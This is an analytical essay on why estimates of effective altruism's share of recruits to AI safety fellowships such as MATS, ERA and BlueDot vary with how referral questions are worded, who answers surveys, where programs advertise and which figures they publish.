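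The analysis uses AUC to assess how well a measure predicts whether an applicant was ranked. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher value on the measure than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect prediction. For the number of kinds of involvement, the AUC was 0.525 (95% confidence interval 0.501 to 0.547).

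Experience in the field may still have made a difference that the number of ticked boxes doesn't capture. Someone who had spent three years at an AI safety organization might tick one box, while someone who had taken a short course, joined a reading group and gone to a conference might tick three. The count also leaves out the quality of the work, which a referee might describe in detail.

Applicants also stated how long they had been involved, which was a somewhat better predictor (AUC 0.597, interval 0.549 to 0.646). The written summary describes both measures as close to 0.5, but the interval for length of involvement excludes 0.5.

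Only 1,235 applicants, 56% of the pool, gave a length of time that MATS's software could use. Most of them presumably had some earlier involvement in AI safety, although the count would include anyone who answered "0 years". The software also discarded long answers, so it may have missed people with complicated histories in the field. At least half of the applicants may therefore have had a tie to AI safety, several times the share with a referee at an AI safety organization.

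That is only a rough inference. The analysis does not give the number of applicants who reported no involvement, which would be the most useful figure for judging how many newcomers MATS attracts. The data on which courses and programs applicants had done is also unreliable, because a fault in the form mixed up the follow-up questions.

MATS does not require a long history in the field, and an applicant without the usual experience could still be a strong candidate. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS says it looks for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook, and it welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience.

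### People who do several fellowships

Some people apply to one fellowship after finishing another. One researcher checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and the Talos Fellowship. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the program in question and 72 had done one after it, so 13 had done one both before and after.

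Among 218 people from MATS, 15.1% had done another fellowship before and 6.9% did one afterwards. Among 84 people from ERA, 9.5% had done one before and 20.2% did one afterwards. The difference between the programs in earlier fellowships could be due to chance, but the difference in later ones is probably real. ERA seems to be a first fellowship for many people who then go on to others.

Some pairs of programs were especially common. The researcher found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, in either direction, and another 13 who had gone between GovAI and ERA. Nine had gone between MATS and AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Many of these people could truthfully have named the first program as their referral source for the second.

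Only 12.4% had done an earlier fellowship, so the researcher concluded that fellowships mostly take people from outside the usual sequence of programs. That is reasonable, but it is little evidence about involvement in EA, because someone who had run a university EA group for three years and taken two BlueDot courses would still count as having no earlier fellowship.

The 12.4% may also be too low, because people tend to leave less competitive programs off their profiles once they have done a better-known one, and the less competitive programs are the ones they are most likely to have done first. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field may be less likely to list a fellowship at all, in which case the sample contains too many people who stayed and perhaps too many who did a second fellowship.

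### Jobs, courses and EA involvement

ARENA reports that eight of the 26 people who completed its bootcamp in May and June 2026 came from AI safety work or fellowships. These eight included independent researchers and people who had recently finished another program. Six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up before the bootcamp began.

Nearly a third of ARENA's participants were already in AI safety, so the program partly serves people whom other programs or employers have recruited. It also chooses people who seem likely to pursue AI safety. The other participants included eight doctoral students, and many of the academics in the group came from other subjects, such as epidemiology and particle physics.

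The previous bootcamp, in January and February 2026, had three AI safety researchers among its 29 participants. The later count of eight was for a broader category that included people coming from fellowships, so the increase isn't evidence of a trend.

ARENA also listed one "effective altruism field-builder" in the earlier group, meaning someone whose job was to expand the EA movement. Published counts of EA ties at AI safety programs are rare, and this one covers only occupations. A software engineer who organized an EA group in the evenings would be listed as a software engineer, so anywhere from one to nearly all of the participants could have been involved in EA.

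Questions about completed courses can be equally uninformative about EA. AISI's *AI Safety Fellowship Application*, the form for a university group's discussion program, includes a question about which technical topics applicants have learned through courses, research or work, with options such as statistics, linear algebra and data structures. The answers could help the organizers judge whether someone can follow the material, but a student could have learned all of these topics in an ordinary computer science degree.

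## How question wording and answer categories change the result

On the same application form, AISI asks "How did you discover this program?" and lists eight answers: email, digital poster, friend, Discord, class, tabling, flyers and other. None mentions effective altruism (EA). Someone who read about the program in an EA group's newsletter would tick "Email", and someone who heard of it from a member of that group would tick "Friend". The form could therefore show an EA share of zero even if every applicant belonged to an EA group.

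The list probably serves AISI well enough, because organizers deciding whether to print more flyers need to know whether flyers work. But it covers only how the message reached applicants, and EA's share depends on who was behind it.

### First contact or final prompt

Referral questions differ in whether they are about the group running a course, the course itself, or the field of AI safety. AI Safety Purdue's *Intro to AI Safety Seminar (Spring 2026)*, the sign-up form for a student group's eight-week course, has the question "How did you hear about us?" "Us" most naturally means the group, so a student who met its members at a fair in September and saw a notice for the seminar in January would probably mention the fair. The notice would be the better answer to "Where did you hear about this opportunity?", the question on Delft AI Safety Initiative's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, a form for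 a similar course in the Netherlands. *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, an application form from the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, has applicants describe their background with AI safety and gives "how did you hear about it" as an example of what to include, so the answers concern first contact with the field.

The Purdue and Delft questions leave applicants to decide whether to give their first contact or their final prompt, which could move EA's share in either direction. If EA groups introduce people to AI safety and programs later reach them through LinkedIn, asking about first contact will give EA the higher share. If people learn about AI safety from a lecture and then find a program on the 80,000 Hours job board, asking about the final prompt will raise the wide count.

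How important a referral channel appears can depend greatly on the question asked. In Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, 13.5% of respondents said they had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, but 58.0% said it was important for getting them involved. Part of the gap exists because respondents could give only one answer to the first question but several to the second. The respondents had already joined the EA movement, so these percentages can't be applied to fellowship applicants.

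A program can avoid the ambiguity by asking two questions. The *Application Survey* from Canada's History, for history award applicants, first asks how they heard of the award and accepts several answers, then asks what motivated them to complete an application and accepts only one. With a form like this, Ines could have ticked her EA group, the BlueDot Impact course and the mailing list in the first question, and only the mailing list in the second. A fellowship would need to reword the second question, because many applicants would name the stipend or the mentors. "What led you to apply this time?" would come closer to asking about the final prompt, especially if the listed answers were all channels.

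Answers to even a clear question depend on memory. In *Source Monitoring*, a review of psychological research, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argue that people rarely store a label saying where they learned something. They usually work it out from other features of the memory, and they confuse sources that resemble each other. An applicant who has seen MATS mentioned on LessWrong, the EA Forum and Slack may therefore name whichever they visit most. Among regular readers of the EA Forum, this would inflate the narrow count.

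Applicants usually find it easier to remember what finally prompted them to apply than how they first heard of the fellowship, because the prompt is more recent. First contact is particularly hard to recall for returning applicants, who have to think back past at least one earlier application.

### One answer or several

When people can give several answers, a program can report either the percentage of people who chose a channel or the channel's percentage of all answers. Respondents to *EA Survey 2022* chose 3.7 factors on average when asked what had been important for getting involved. 80,000 Hours was chosen by 58.0% of respondents but made up about 16% of all answers. Both figures are correct, but they could give readers very different ideas of how important 80,000 Hours was.

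Sleegers and Moss used each factor's share of all answers to compare people who had joined EA in different years, because newcomers had encountered fewer of the listed factors. For fellowships, this method has the drawback of giving more weight to applicants with many ties. Suppose one applicant ticks an EA group, the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, and another ticks only LinkedIn. Half of the applicants named an EA channel, whether we count only EA-named channels or include EA-linked ones too. But EA-named channels received two of the five answers (40%), and including EA-linked channels raises this to three (60%).

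Percentages of people also can't be added together when respondents can choose more than one answer. In the same survey, 58.0% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours and 36.8% chose EA groups. Many people may have chosen both, so the share who chose at least one could be anywhere from 58.0% to 94.8%. To count the people who chose at least one, a program has to go back to the individual records.

Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, found that people chose more items when they had to answer yes or no to each one than when they could tick all that applied. If a fellowship switched from tick-all-that-apply to yes-or-no questions, the percentages for EA groups and most other channels would probably rise.

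### Fixed lists and free text

People choose an answer from a list more often than they think of it themselves. In an experiment described in *Writing Survey Questions*, the Pew Research Center asked voters after the 2008 US presidential election what issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was one of five listed answers, 58% chose it, but 35% of those who had no list mentioned it. Among voters who had the list, 8% gave an answer other than the listed five, compared with 43% of those who had no list.

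If a fellowship lists "EA group or EA Forum" as an option, more applicants are likely to choose it than would have written it in. If the list has no EA option, fewer applicants will report hearing of the fellowship that way. The number of options also limits what staff can learn. Apart Research's *Heron AI Security Fellowship* form has six answers to "How did you hear about this fellowship?", while *EA Survey 2022* had 20. With only six, a program will probably have to combine channels that should be counted separately.

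Even with 20 options to choose from, 283 people in the survey chose "Other". Sleegers and Moss found that 116 of them (41%) had written something that fitted an existing category, and moved those answers there. A program that doesn't read its "Other" answers will miss some people who came through EA.

Free-text questions avoid steering applicants towards particular answers, but staff have to classify what people write. The answer "A friend from my EA group sent me the 80,000 Hours job board" could count as a personal recommendation, an EA-named channel or an EA-linked one. If staff want only one category per person, they need a rule for such cases, and readers need to know it.

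Combining or splitting categories can also change which channel looks most important. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 14% of respondents had first heard of EA from a personal contact, while LessWrong and 80,000 Hours tied for second place at 9.6% each. Books were a separate category from articles and blog posts. *EA Survey 2020* combined the two and reports that together they had made up roughly 11% in 2019. The combined category would have ranked second in 2019 with the same answers.

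Rethink Priorities also changed the categories between 2018 and 2019, and warned that the two years' results were not directly comparable. The same caution applies to a fellowship that adds "EA Forum" to its form, because the share of applicants who report an EA source might well rise in the next round even if applicants found the program in the same ways as before.

Some answer categories combine things that can't be separated afterwards. The *Summer 2022 ML Safety Scholars Application* (2022), for a nine-week summer program for undergraduates, has a single tick-box for having completed "AGI Safety Fundamentals or an AI safety reading group". The first is an EA-linked course, but the second could be any group of students who met to read papers. The form also asks applicants to describe any previous involvement with EA. That question identifies prior ties much more directly than a referral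 question does, though some applicants may take it as a hint that involvement would help them get in.

### Friends, groups, podcasts and job boards

Four common answers are ambiguous even when the applicant remembers perfectly.

The answer "friend" identifies a relationship but not how the friend knew of the program. Even asking how the applicant knows the friend may not reveal this, because two people can be both classmates and members of the same EA group.

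"University group" could mean an EA group, an AI safety group or a machine-learning club. At some universities the same students may run two of these and announce programs in both. Asking for the group's name would at least show which one the applicant meant.

The EA Survey's "Podcast" category doesn't show which podcast people heard or who else worked on the episode. In the comments on the 2022 edition, someone from EA NYC, a local group, asked which podcasts had introduced people to EA. The survey team checked the written descriptions and found that 62.6% of the podcasts people named were the one hosted by Sam Harris, an American writer. Another commenter, from Giving What We Can, an EA organization that encourages people to pledge money to charity, said an episode about its pledge had contributed significantly to an increase in podcast answers in 2020. Staff had done a lot of work for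 that episode, but the survey would credit the podcast.

Listeners cannot know about that work, so they naturally answer "podcast". Something similar would happen if William MacAskill talked about careers in AI safety on an outside podcast. To tick "80,000 Hours", a listener would have to know that he helped found it, remember this when filling in the form, and decide that it mattered more than the podcast. If the form asked for the names of the podcast and the guest, staff could identify MacAskill, but they would still have to decide whether his appearance made the podcast an EA channel. Those names also would not reveal work like that of Giving What We Can.

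The meaning of the answer "job board" depends on where the program advertised. The two job boards that MATS used in 2023 belonged to 80,000 Hours and AGI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot's course. Both are EA-linked, so most MATS applicants who wrote "job board" that year probably belonged in the wide count. An applicant to ERA's winter 2026 program who gave the same answer could mean the EA opportunities board, which would put them in the narrow count, or a university careers page, which would put them in neither.

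### An invented example with 100 applicants

In an invented example, 100 applicants to a fellowship each give one answer about how they heard of it. Twelve name EA groups or the EA Forum, 20 name 80,000 Hours, 10 LessWrong, 15 a university AI safety group or course, 18 a friend, 10 social media, 8 a laboratory or professor, and 7 something else.

| Channels counted as EA | People added | EA's share |
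|---|---|---|
| EA groups and the EA Forum (narrow count) | 12 | 12% |
| 80,000 Hours as well (wide count) | 20 | 32% |
| LessWrong as well | 10 | 42% |
| University AI safety groups and courses as well | 15 | 57% |
| Half of the friends as well | 9 | 66% |

Whether to include 80,000 Hours depends on what the figure is for. People in EA founded 80,000 Hours, so the 20 applicants who used its job board belong in an estimate of how much recruitment relies on institutions that EA built. But including them makes the figure a poor guide to how many recruits belong to the movement, since someone can use the board without knowing anything about EA. Among people who had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, Sleegers and Moss found that the largest group had come across 80,000 Hours in an independent search, for instance for "ethical careers". Some fellowship applicants may never have gone on to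 learn about EA.

LessWrong is harder to classify. The EA Survey shows that many people in EA first heard of the movement there, but not what share of LessWrong's readers joined EA. Because EA did not create the forum, it is better to report the 10 applicants from LessWrong separately. *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* does this for prior ties and has a separate question about the rationality community.

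In this example, the claim that most recruits come through EA depends on counting the 15 people who came through university AI safety groups. Some of these groups have links to EA through their founders or funders, and many use material from EA-linked organizations. AI Safety Purdue, for example, adapts its seminar from two BlueDot courses. But a lecturer with no connection to EA could use the same courses, and a student who joins after seeing a flyer may not know where the reading list came from. If staff counted only applicants from groups with a documented link to EA, they could include anywhere from none to all 15, putting EA's share between 42% and 57%.

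The case for including friends is that people often recommend programs they know from their own communities, and in a small field many of those people will have EA ties. Counting half of them is only a guess. The share would stay at 57% if none of the friends had such ties and reach 75% if all of them did. Another approach is to assume that friends resemble the other 82 applicants, 32 of whom (39%) came through EA channels on the wide count. About 7 of the 18 friends would then count, and the wide share would rise from 32% to 39%. This is no more certain than adding half, but the assumption is explicit.

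The original 12 are the safest group to include because the channel has EA in its name, though they may not all belong to the movement.

MATS said it generally drew its scholars in 2023 from the "AI safety and EA communities". That description would cover the 57% in this example, although only 12% of applicants named a channel with EA in its name.

The wording of the question could change the result for the same 100 people. Suppose the question asked what finally prompted them to apply, and 6 of the 10 who named social media had first heard of the program in an EA group. If everyone else first heard of it through the channel they named, a question about first contact would raise the narrow count from 12% to 18%. If applicants could give both answers, 18% of them would name EA groups or the EA Forum, but those would make up 17% of the 106 answers. With a list of answer options like AISI's,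 the narrow count could be zero.

### The fault in MATS's 2026 form

Staff can reclassify answers later only if the form collected them properly. On MATS's summer 2026 form, some of the tick-boxes for earlier involvement in AI safety opened a panel of further questions. According to MATS, two of these panels were swapped, so applicants who ticked "research program" got the panel for structured courses, and vice versa.

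On this form, an applicant who had taken a BlueDot course but never done a research program would have ticked "structured course" and then seen questions about research programs. They might have left these blank or entered BlueDot in the wrong place. Applicants who ticked both the course and research program boxes saw both sets of questions and could give details of each.

The names of courses and programs are therefore unreliable for everyone who did not tick both boxes. The ticks and the answers about how long people had been involved are unaffected. MATS can still count the applicants who said they had taken a structured course, but can't reliably tell how many took BlueDot's.

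Losing the names is a serious problem for anyone studying EA's role, because they distinguish EA-linked courses from ordinary university ones. Using only the applicants who ticked both boxes would avoid this problem, but they had done at least two kinds of activity and may have had more ties to EA than the rest. Treating a blank as "no BlueDot course" would cause the opposite error by leaving out people like Ines.

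According to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, someone named Sanyu pointed out the fault after the form had collected the answers, while MATS was analysing how it had selected applicants for policy and governance research. For later rounds, MATS suggests considering questions about the depth of people's involvement instead of the tick-boxes. Such questions might help mentors choose fellows, but they would reveal links to EA only if applicants also named the courses, groups and programs they had been part of.

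## How self-selection and admission shape who is counted

Even a clear question on a working form can give a misleading figure for effective altruism (EA). EA's reported share can change with where a program advertises, who answers the question, whom the program admits or what it publishes, even if people keep discovering AI safety in the same ways.

### Where programs advertise

In early 2021 AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people start careers in AI safety, surveyed people interested in the field about what they needed. One of the organizers later estimated from the timing of the responses that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos. Presumably many responses arrived soon after Miles mentioned the survey. The estimate appears in a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*.

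Timing is only a rough guide to who came from YouTube, because a viewer who responded two weeks later would be missed, and someone who came from elsewhere on a busy day would be counted as a viewer. But if the estimate is close, a referral question would have shown YouTube as the main source. In BlueDot Impact's March 2024 course, Miles and four other sources together accounted for only 5% of the people accepted. The two groups differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from where each organization did its outreach.

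The analyst had the data but originally described the respondents as people AI Safety Support had worked with before. The organizer corrected this, explaining that most had had no earlier contact with the organization and that the team had shared the survey as widely as it could.

The mix of respondents can also change while a survey is open. AI Safety Support used an EA Forum post to reply to some respondents' requests and invite readers who had missed the survey to take it. Anyone who responded because of that post came through an EA channel, so EA's share could have been higher after the post.

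CHERI, the Swiss existential risk fellowship, reached newcomers by advertising outside the usual networks. In 2022 it had about 80 applicants and 21 participants. It advertised in EA Slack workspaces, through personal messages, at a conference run by a similar program at Stanford, and in Swiss university newsletters. According to its founder, Naomi Nederlof, most of the applicants who were new to existential risk research came through the newsletters.

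The University of Chicago's existential risk fellowship advertised only to the university's students that summer. The person who ran it said that about two thirds of its fellows were new to EA or existential risk. These programs covered several risks besides AI, and fellows who were new to the subject could still have heard of the program through an EA channel. Still, advertising to a whole university will reach many people whom the EA Forum does not.

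Advertising in more EA groups and newsletters should therefore raise EA's share, while advertising through more university departments should lower it. For summer 2026, MATS posted its call for applications on the EA Forum and sent it to Corpora, a mailing list for researchers who work with language data. If a program adds lists like Corpora from one year to the next, EA's share will probably fall even if the EA Forum brings in as many people as before.

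A single researcher's stream can also have its own advertising. MATS (2025) announced Neel Nanda's stream separately on DMANET, the mailing list for discrete mathematics, with a deadline of 23 December, while the main call was open until 18 January. MATS includes the people who went through Nanda's process in its totals for the applicant pool but excludes them from its comparisons of streams. A referral figure for the whole pool would therefore include people who may have applied because of one well-known researcher.

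People who see an advertisement also have to decide whether they have a chance of getting in. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants do not need prior AI safety experience and all backgrounds are welcome. Newcomers who believe this may apply, which would lower EA's share, but those who assume the program really wants insiders will not apply and so will be missing from the referral data.

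### Who answers the question

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship, 300 of them through EA channels, and the program later surveys them all. If 80% of the EA applicants and 40% of the others reply, the program gets 240 replies from the first group and 280 from the second. EA applicants then make up 46% of the 520 replies, although they were 30% of the applicants.

The two response rates affect EA's share of the answers only through their ratio. If *p* is EA's true share and EA applicants are *r* times as likely to reply as others, EA's share of the answers is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). For example, if the response rates are 40% and 20%, a true share of 30% will look like 46%, and any true share above one third will look like a majority. If EA applicants are instead half as likely to reply as others, a true share of 30% will look like 18%.

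A reader who knew only that 520 of the 1,000 had replied, and that 240 of those had come through EA, could say only that the true share was between 24% (if none of the other 480 had come through EA) and 72% (if all of them had).

A program can avoid this problem by requiring an answer on the application form. AISI's form marks the referral question as required with an asterisk. Applicants in a hurry may still choose an option carelessly. If the fellowship in the example moved its question from the survey to the form, EA's share would appear to fall from 46% to 30%, even though the applicants were the same.

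Many fellows can leave surveys unanswered even when staff try hard to get replies. In summer 2022, CHERI and the existential risk programs at Stanford and Cambridge gave their 78 fellows three joint surveys. Each program set aside time for fellows to complete them, and some sent several reminders. Sixty-eight fellows completed at least one survey, 50 completed the last and 20 completed all three.

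The surveys were anonymous, and only the last one had a question about which program the fellow was in. The organizers could match the first and last surveys for only 25 fellows, about a third of the total. If the first survey had included a referral question, they could have broken down the answers by program only for those 25.

#### Evidence from the EA Survey

The best evidence that people with closer ties to a community are more likely to answer a survey of it comes from the EA Survey. Rethink Priorities estimated that the 2019 survey included about 40% of highly engaged members of the EA community, based on comparisons with other counts of the same groups. For example, 613 respondents said they were members of the EA Forum, which had 1,522 active accounts. Similarly, 907 said they belonged to local groups, whose organizers estimated 2,124 regular attendees in total.

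Rethink Priorities had no such counts for moderately engaged people, meaning those who had read several articles or gone to regular events and sometimes considered EA principles. It expected a lower response rate from them and tried two assumptions, 30% and 10%. Highly engaged people made up 56% of the respondents in these two groups combined, but they would make up 49% of the groups' actual population under the 30% assumption and 24% under the 10% assumption.

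How people reach a survey also affects its results. In one round of the EA Survey, 50.7% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in EA. This fell to 45% when the survey team excluded people who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. The team warned that this exclusion probably overcorrects, since people influenced by 80,000 Hours are also more likely to see its links.

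A fellowship that sends its survey through an AI safety Slack workspace or an EA newsletter could miss applicants who don't use those channels. Emailing every applicant directly gives everyone a chance to answer, but people who feel part of the community may still be more willing to reply, which would make EA's share too high. However, someone who came from a physics department and loved the program might be just as keen to reply, and no fellowship appears to have published response rates by referral source.

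Surveys of former fellows also mix recruitment from different years. In its 2025 alumni survey, MATS could match 106 respondents to a cohort. Sixty-three came from the four most recent cohorts and only ten from the earliest. If MATS asked in such a survey how people first heard of it, the answers would mostly describe recent recruitment, and the figure for any early cohort would depend on a handful of people.

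### Whether applicants shade their answers

Applicants may also change their answers if they think staff will judge them. In its 2023 round, ERA chose not to ask applicants what they would do that summer if it rejected them, because it didn't want to give them a "perverse incentive" to make their alternatives look worse than they were. ERA's decision is not evidence that applicants do change their answers.

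Applicants have less obvious reasons to favor one answer to a referral question over another. BlueDot staff largely ignored the referral source when selecting participants for the March 2024 course, but applicants may not have known that. Someone who had found a program through both LinkedIn and the EA Forum might mention only the Forum, to show they knew the field. Someone else might leave out EA because they thought a reviewer would dislike it, or because they no longer wanted the label.

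Nobody appears to have tested whether applicants to AI safety programs do either of these things. The effect on EA's share is unknown, and its direction could change as EA's reputation improves or worsens. A referral question can also have several truthful answers, as it did for Ines, so a small preference for one answer could affect the results without anyone lying.

Anonymity would reduce the incentive, but a program can't use anonymous answers to compare applicants with fellows. Anonymity also led to lost data in the joint survey of 2022, where fellows made up their own anonymous codes. Some of the codes were identical, so the organizers had to discard four sets of answers.

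### MATS's score for views on AI risk

For summer 2026, MATS had applicants put a set of AI risks in order and scored, from 0 to 100, how closely each person's order matched a reference order. Applicants with higher scores tended to be more successful. MATS reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of those whose scores were in the top fifth and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth.

The table also gives the share of applicants who interested at least one research stream. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* defines interest as inviting an applicant to an interview or work test, sending them a take-home test, or ranking them.

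| Fifth of applicants, by score | Average score | A stream took an interest | Mentors ranked them | Ranked, as a share of those who drew interest (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Third | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

Streams took an interest in about twice as large a share of the top-scoring fifth of applicants as of the bottom fifth. Among the applicants who drew interest, mentors then ranked about twice as large a share of the top fifth as of the bottom fifth. The mentors' choices, which are the third stage, therefore account for about half of the fourfold gap, so the table doesn't support the written conclusion that the score's effect mostly arises before that stage.

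The score also remained a useful predictor among third-stage applicants in the experimental track. Its AUC was 0.612 for that group (confidence interval 0.562 to 0.661) and 0.646 for the whole pool (0.607 to 0.688), and the intervals overlap.

These results don't show that mentors chose people because of their views, since applicants with better research skills might also have thought more about AI risk. MATS had a composite score for research, technical and soft skills that did not include the risk ranking. In the experimental track, this skill score had an AUC of 0.82 across the whole pool and predicted success much better than the risk score did.

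MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tested whether adding the risk score to the skill score improved predictions of which third-stage applicants would succeed. The AUC rose by 0.028, from 0.678 to 0.705 after rounding, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −0.006 to 0.062, so the risk score may have added a little information or none.

#### Whether the score favors EA channels

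Applicants who come through EA channels may be more likely to know which risks AI safety researchers consider most serious. Someone who has taken a BlueDot course or read LessWrong for years has probably seen those risks discussed many times. But a computer scientist could independently rank the risks the same way, and a committed effective altruist could disagree with that ranking. MATS has not published scores by referral source, so whether the score favors EA applicants is untested.

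The table sets a rough limit on how much it could matter. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants came through EA, and all 300 scored higher than everyone else. If applicants' chances of being ranked depended only on which fifth of the scores they were in, mentors would rank about 41 EA applicants and 45 others, raising EA's share from 30% of applicants to 47% of those ranked. If all 300 scored lower than everyone else, EA's share would fall to 15%. The real effect is almost certainly smaller than either, because no channel's applicants would all score above or below everyone else.

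ERA's fellows, by contrast, came from each source in roughly the same proportions as its applicants, even though its interviews tested knowledge of the field. ERA would probably have noticed a change from 30% to 47% in the share coming through EA, since that would have meant about 15 of its 31 fellows instead of nine, but it could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points.

Admissions at other programs may well have changed the mix of referral sources. BlueDot accepted applicants from 80,000 Hours at a high rate, which raised the wide count among its participants. MATS mentors favored returning applicants and those with referees at AI safety organizations, but neither group necessarily came through EA.

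CHERI chose some applicants because they knew less about existential risk or EA. Nederlof said the program might make more difference to them than to people who were already committed and could get into something similar. This would make EA's share of the cohort lower than its share of applicants. The Cambridge program had more than 650 applications for about 24 places that year, and one of the people involved suggested that it might have selected more for prior engagement with existential risk than the Chicago fellowship did.

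Admission criteria can also change between rounds. MATS was considering selecting more strictly for commitment to AI safety, as Chris Ackerman had recommended in a memo. The overview of its analysis recommends keeping the risk score but not "blindly" trusting it. If MATS gives the score more weight in later rounds, EA's share of fellows could change even if its share of applicants doesn't.

### Which figures programs publish

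A 2026 audit of 17 talent programs found response rates for only two programs' outcome surveys. It also found that none of the programs had published a comparison with rejected applicants, and that only two had put cautions about method next to their headline figures. MATS, one of the more open programs, gave a response rate of 46% for an alumni survey. BlueDot claimed that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or say how many graduates the figure covered.

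The audit's author is a program evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. They used AI to search for and extract the findings, then checked every figure against the live page. This check would catch invented or misread figures, but not a report that the search had missed. The counts of what programs left out are therefore less reliable than the figures the author found, though a few missed reports would not change the overall pattern.

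Some evaluations may also have been done but not published. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact without publishing them. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training and was not among the 17, said the audit had prompted it to publish an assessment, including a response rate, that it had previously used only in a funding application.

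Kidd also questioned the audit's observation that the best-funded programs shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, a small program, had commissioned and published an outside assessment. Kidd thought it did so because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded organizations had less reason to. He added that MATS had the most money of the programs and tried to share a lot of data. Whether or not he is right about AI Safety Camp, a program's reason for publishing can affect which figures readers see.

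The audit doesn't establish how many programs collect referral data but keep it private, and incentives could affect which ones publish. A program might prefer not to publicize a high EA share if it wants to appeal to universities or government, but might be happy to if it wants money from EA donors. Programs that report on the EA Forum, as ERA did, may also have closer ties to EA than those that don't, in which case the published figures would overstate EA's share across the field.

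Kidd's 2023 referral chart appeared in a reply to people who worried that MATS was building a mass movement, where a large share from existing communities was reassuring. That doesn't make the chart wrong, but MATS would have had less reason to publish it there if most people had come from somewhere else. Nobody outside the programs can compare the published figures with the unpublished ones, so we don't know how selective publication affects EA's reported share across the field.
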